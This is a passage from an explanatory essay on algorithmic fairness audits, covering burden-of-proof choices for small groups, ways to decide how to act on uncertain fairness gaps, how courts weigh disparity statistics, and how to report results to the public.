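For very small groups, the verdict can depend on the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an "optimist", who assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist", who assumes the reverse. Suppose a model must be at least 80% accurate for every group, and one group has ten people. If the model is right about six of them, the upper end of the optimist's interval is 85%, so the optimist accepts the model. If it is right about nine, the lower end of the pessimist's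 interval is 74%, so the pessimist rejects it. Both verdicts depend mostly on the starting assumption, so an auditor should report that the model's accuracy for this group cannot be determined.

An organisation must still decide what to do when a result is undetermined. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose choosing between four responses: change the model, monitor it, collect more data, or take no immediate action. The choice depends on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the group, and the costs of acting and waiting. In their simulations, this approach reduced the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. That figure depends on the costs Fan and Wang assigned to false alarms and missed bias, which an organisation might weigh differently.

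Measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse need less evidence. The lender could have a person review the roughly 30 applicants in its threshold band while it collects more data. Replacing the model would be a much bigger step, so it would justify waiting for a clearer result.

### Courts and the public

Fuller reports are also harder to use. A journalist or job applicant may not know what to do with two tables and a set of intervals, and the parties in a lawsuit can dispute each extra number.

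Courts already have to weigh this kind of evidence. Black and colleagues note that US courts have avoided prescribing one statistical test or cut-off. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) reports that EU case law has no fixed threshold for an illegal disparity either. Counts are more useful than a bare ratio to a judge who decides case by case, because experts for both sides can start from the same figures. Black and colleagues add that courts have long required people alleging discrimination to show that a disparity isn't the result of chance or an unusual comparison. They argue that companies claiming to be fair should meet a similar standard.

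A report for the public can put the most important information in its first line: "The impact ratio is 0.82, but three fewer acceptances in group B, or a threshold of 0.51, would take it below 0.80." The tables can follow for readers who want to check. More disclosure may not lead to better decisions, though. Tomar proposes a reporting standard with nine items, including the rule for choosing between methods and how often the worst-off group changes when the audit is rerun. He has not yet tested it with the regulators and procurement officers who would read the reports.
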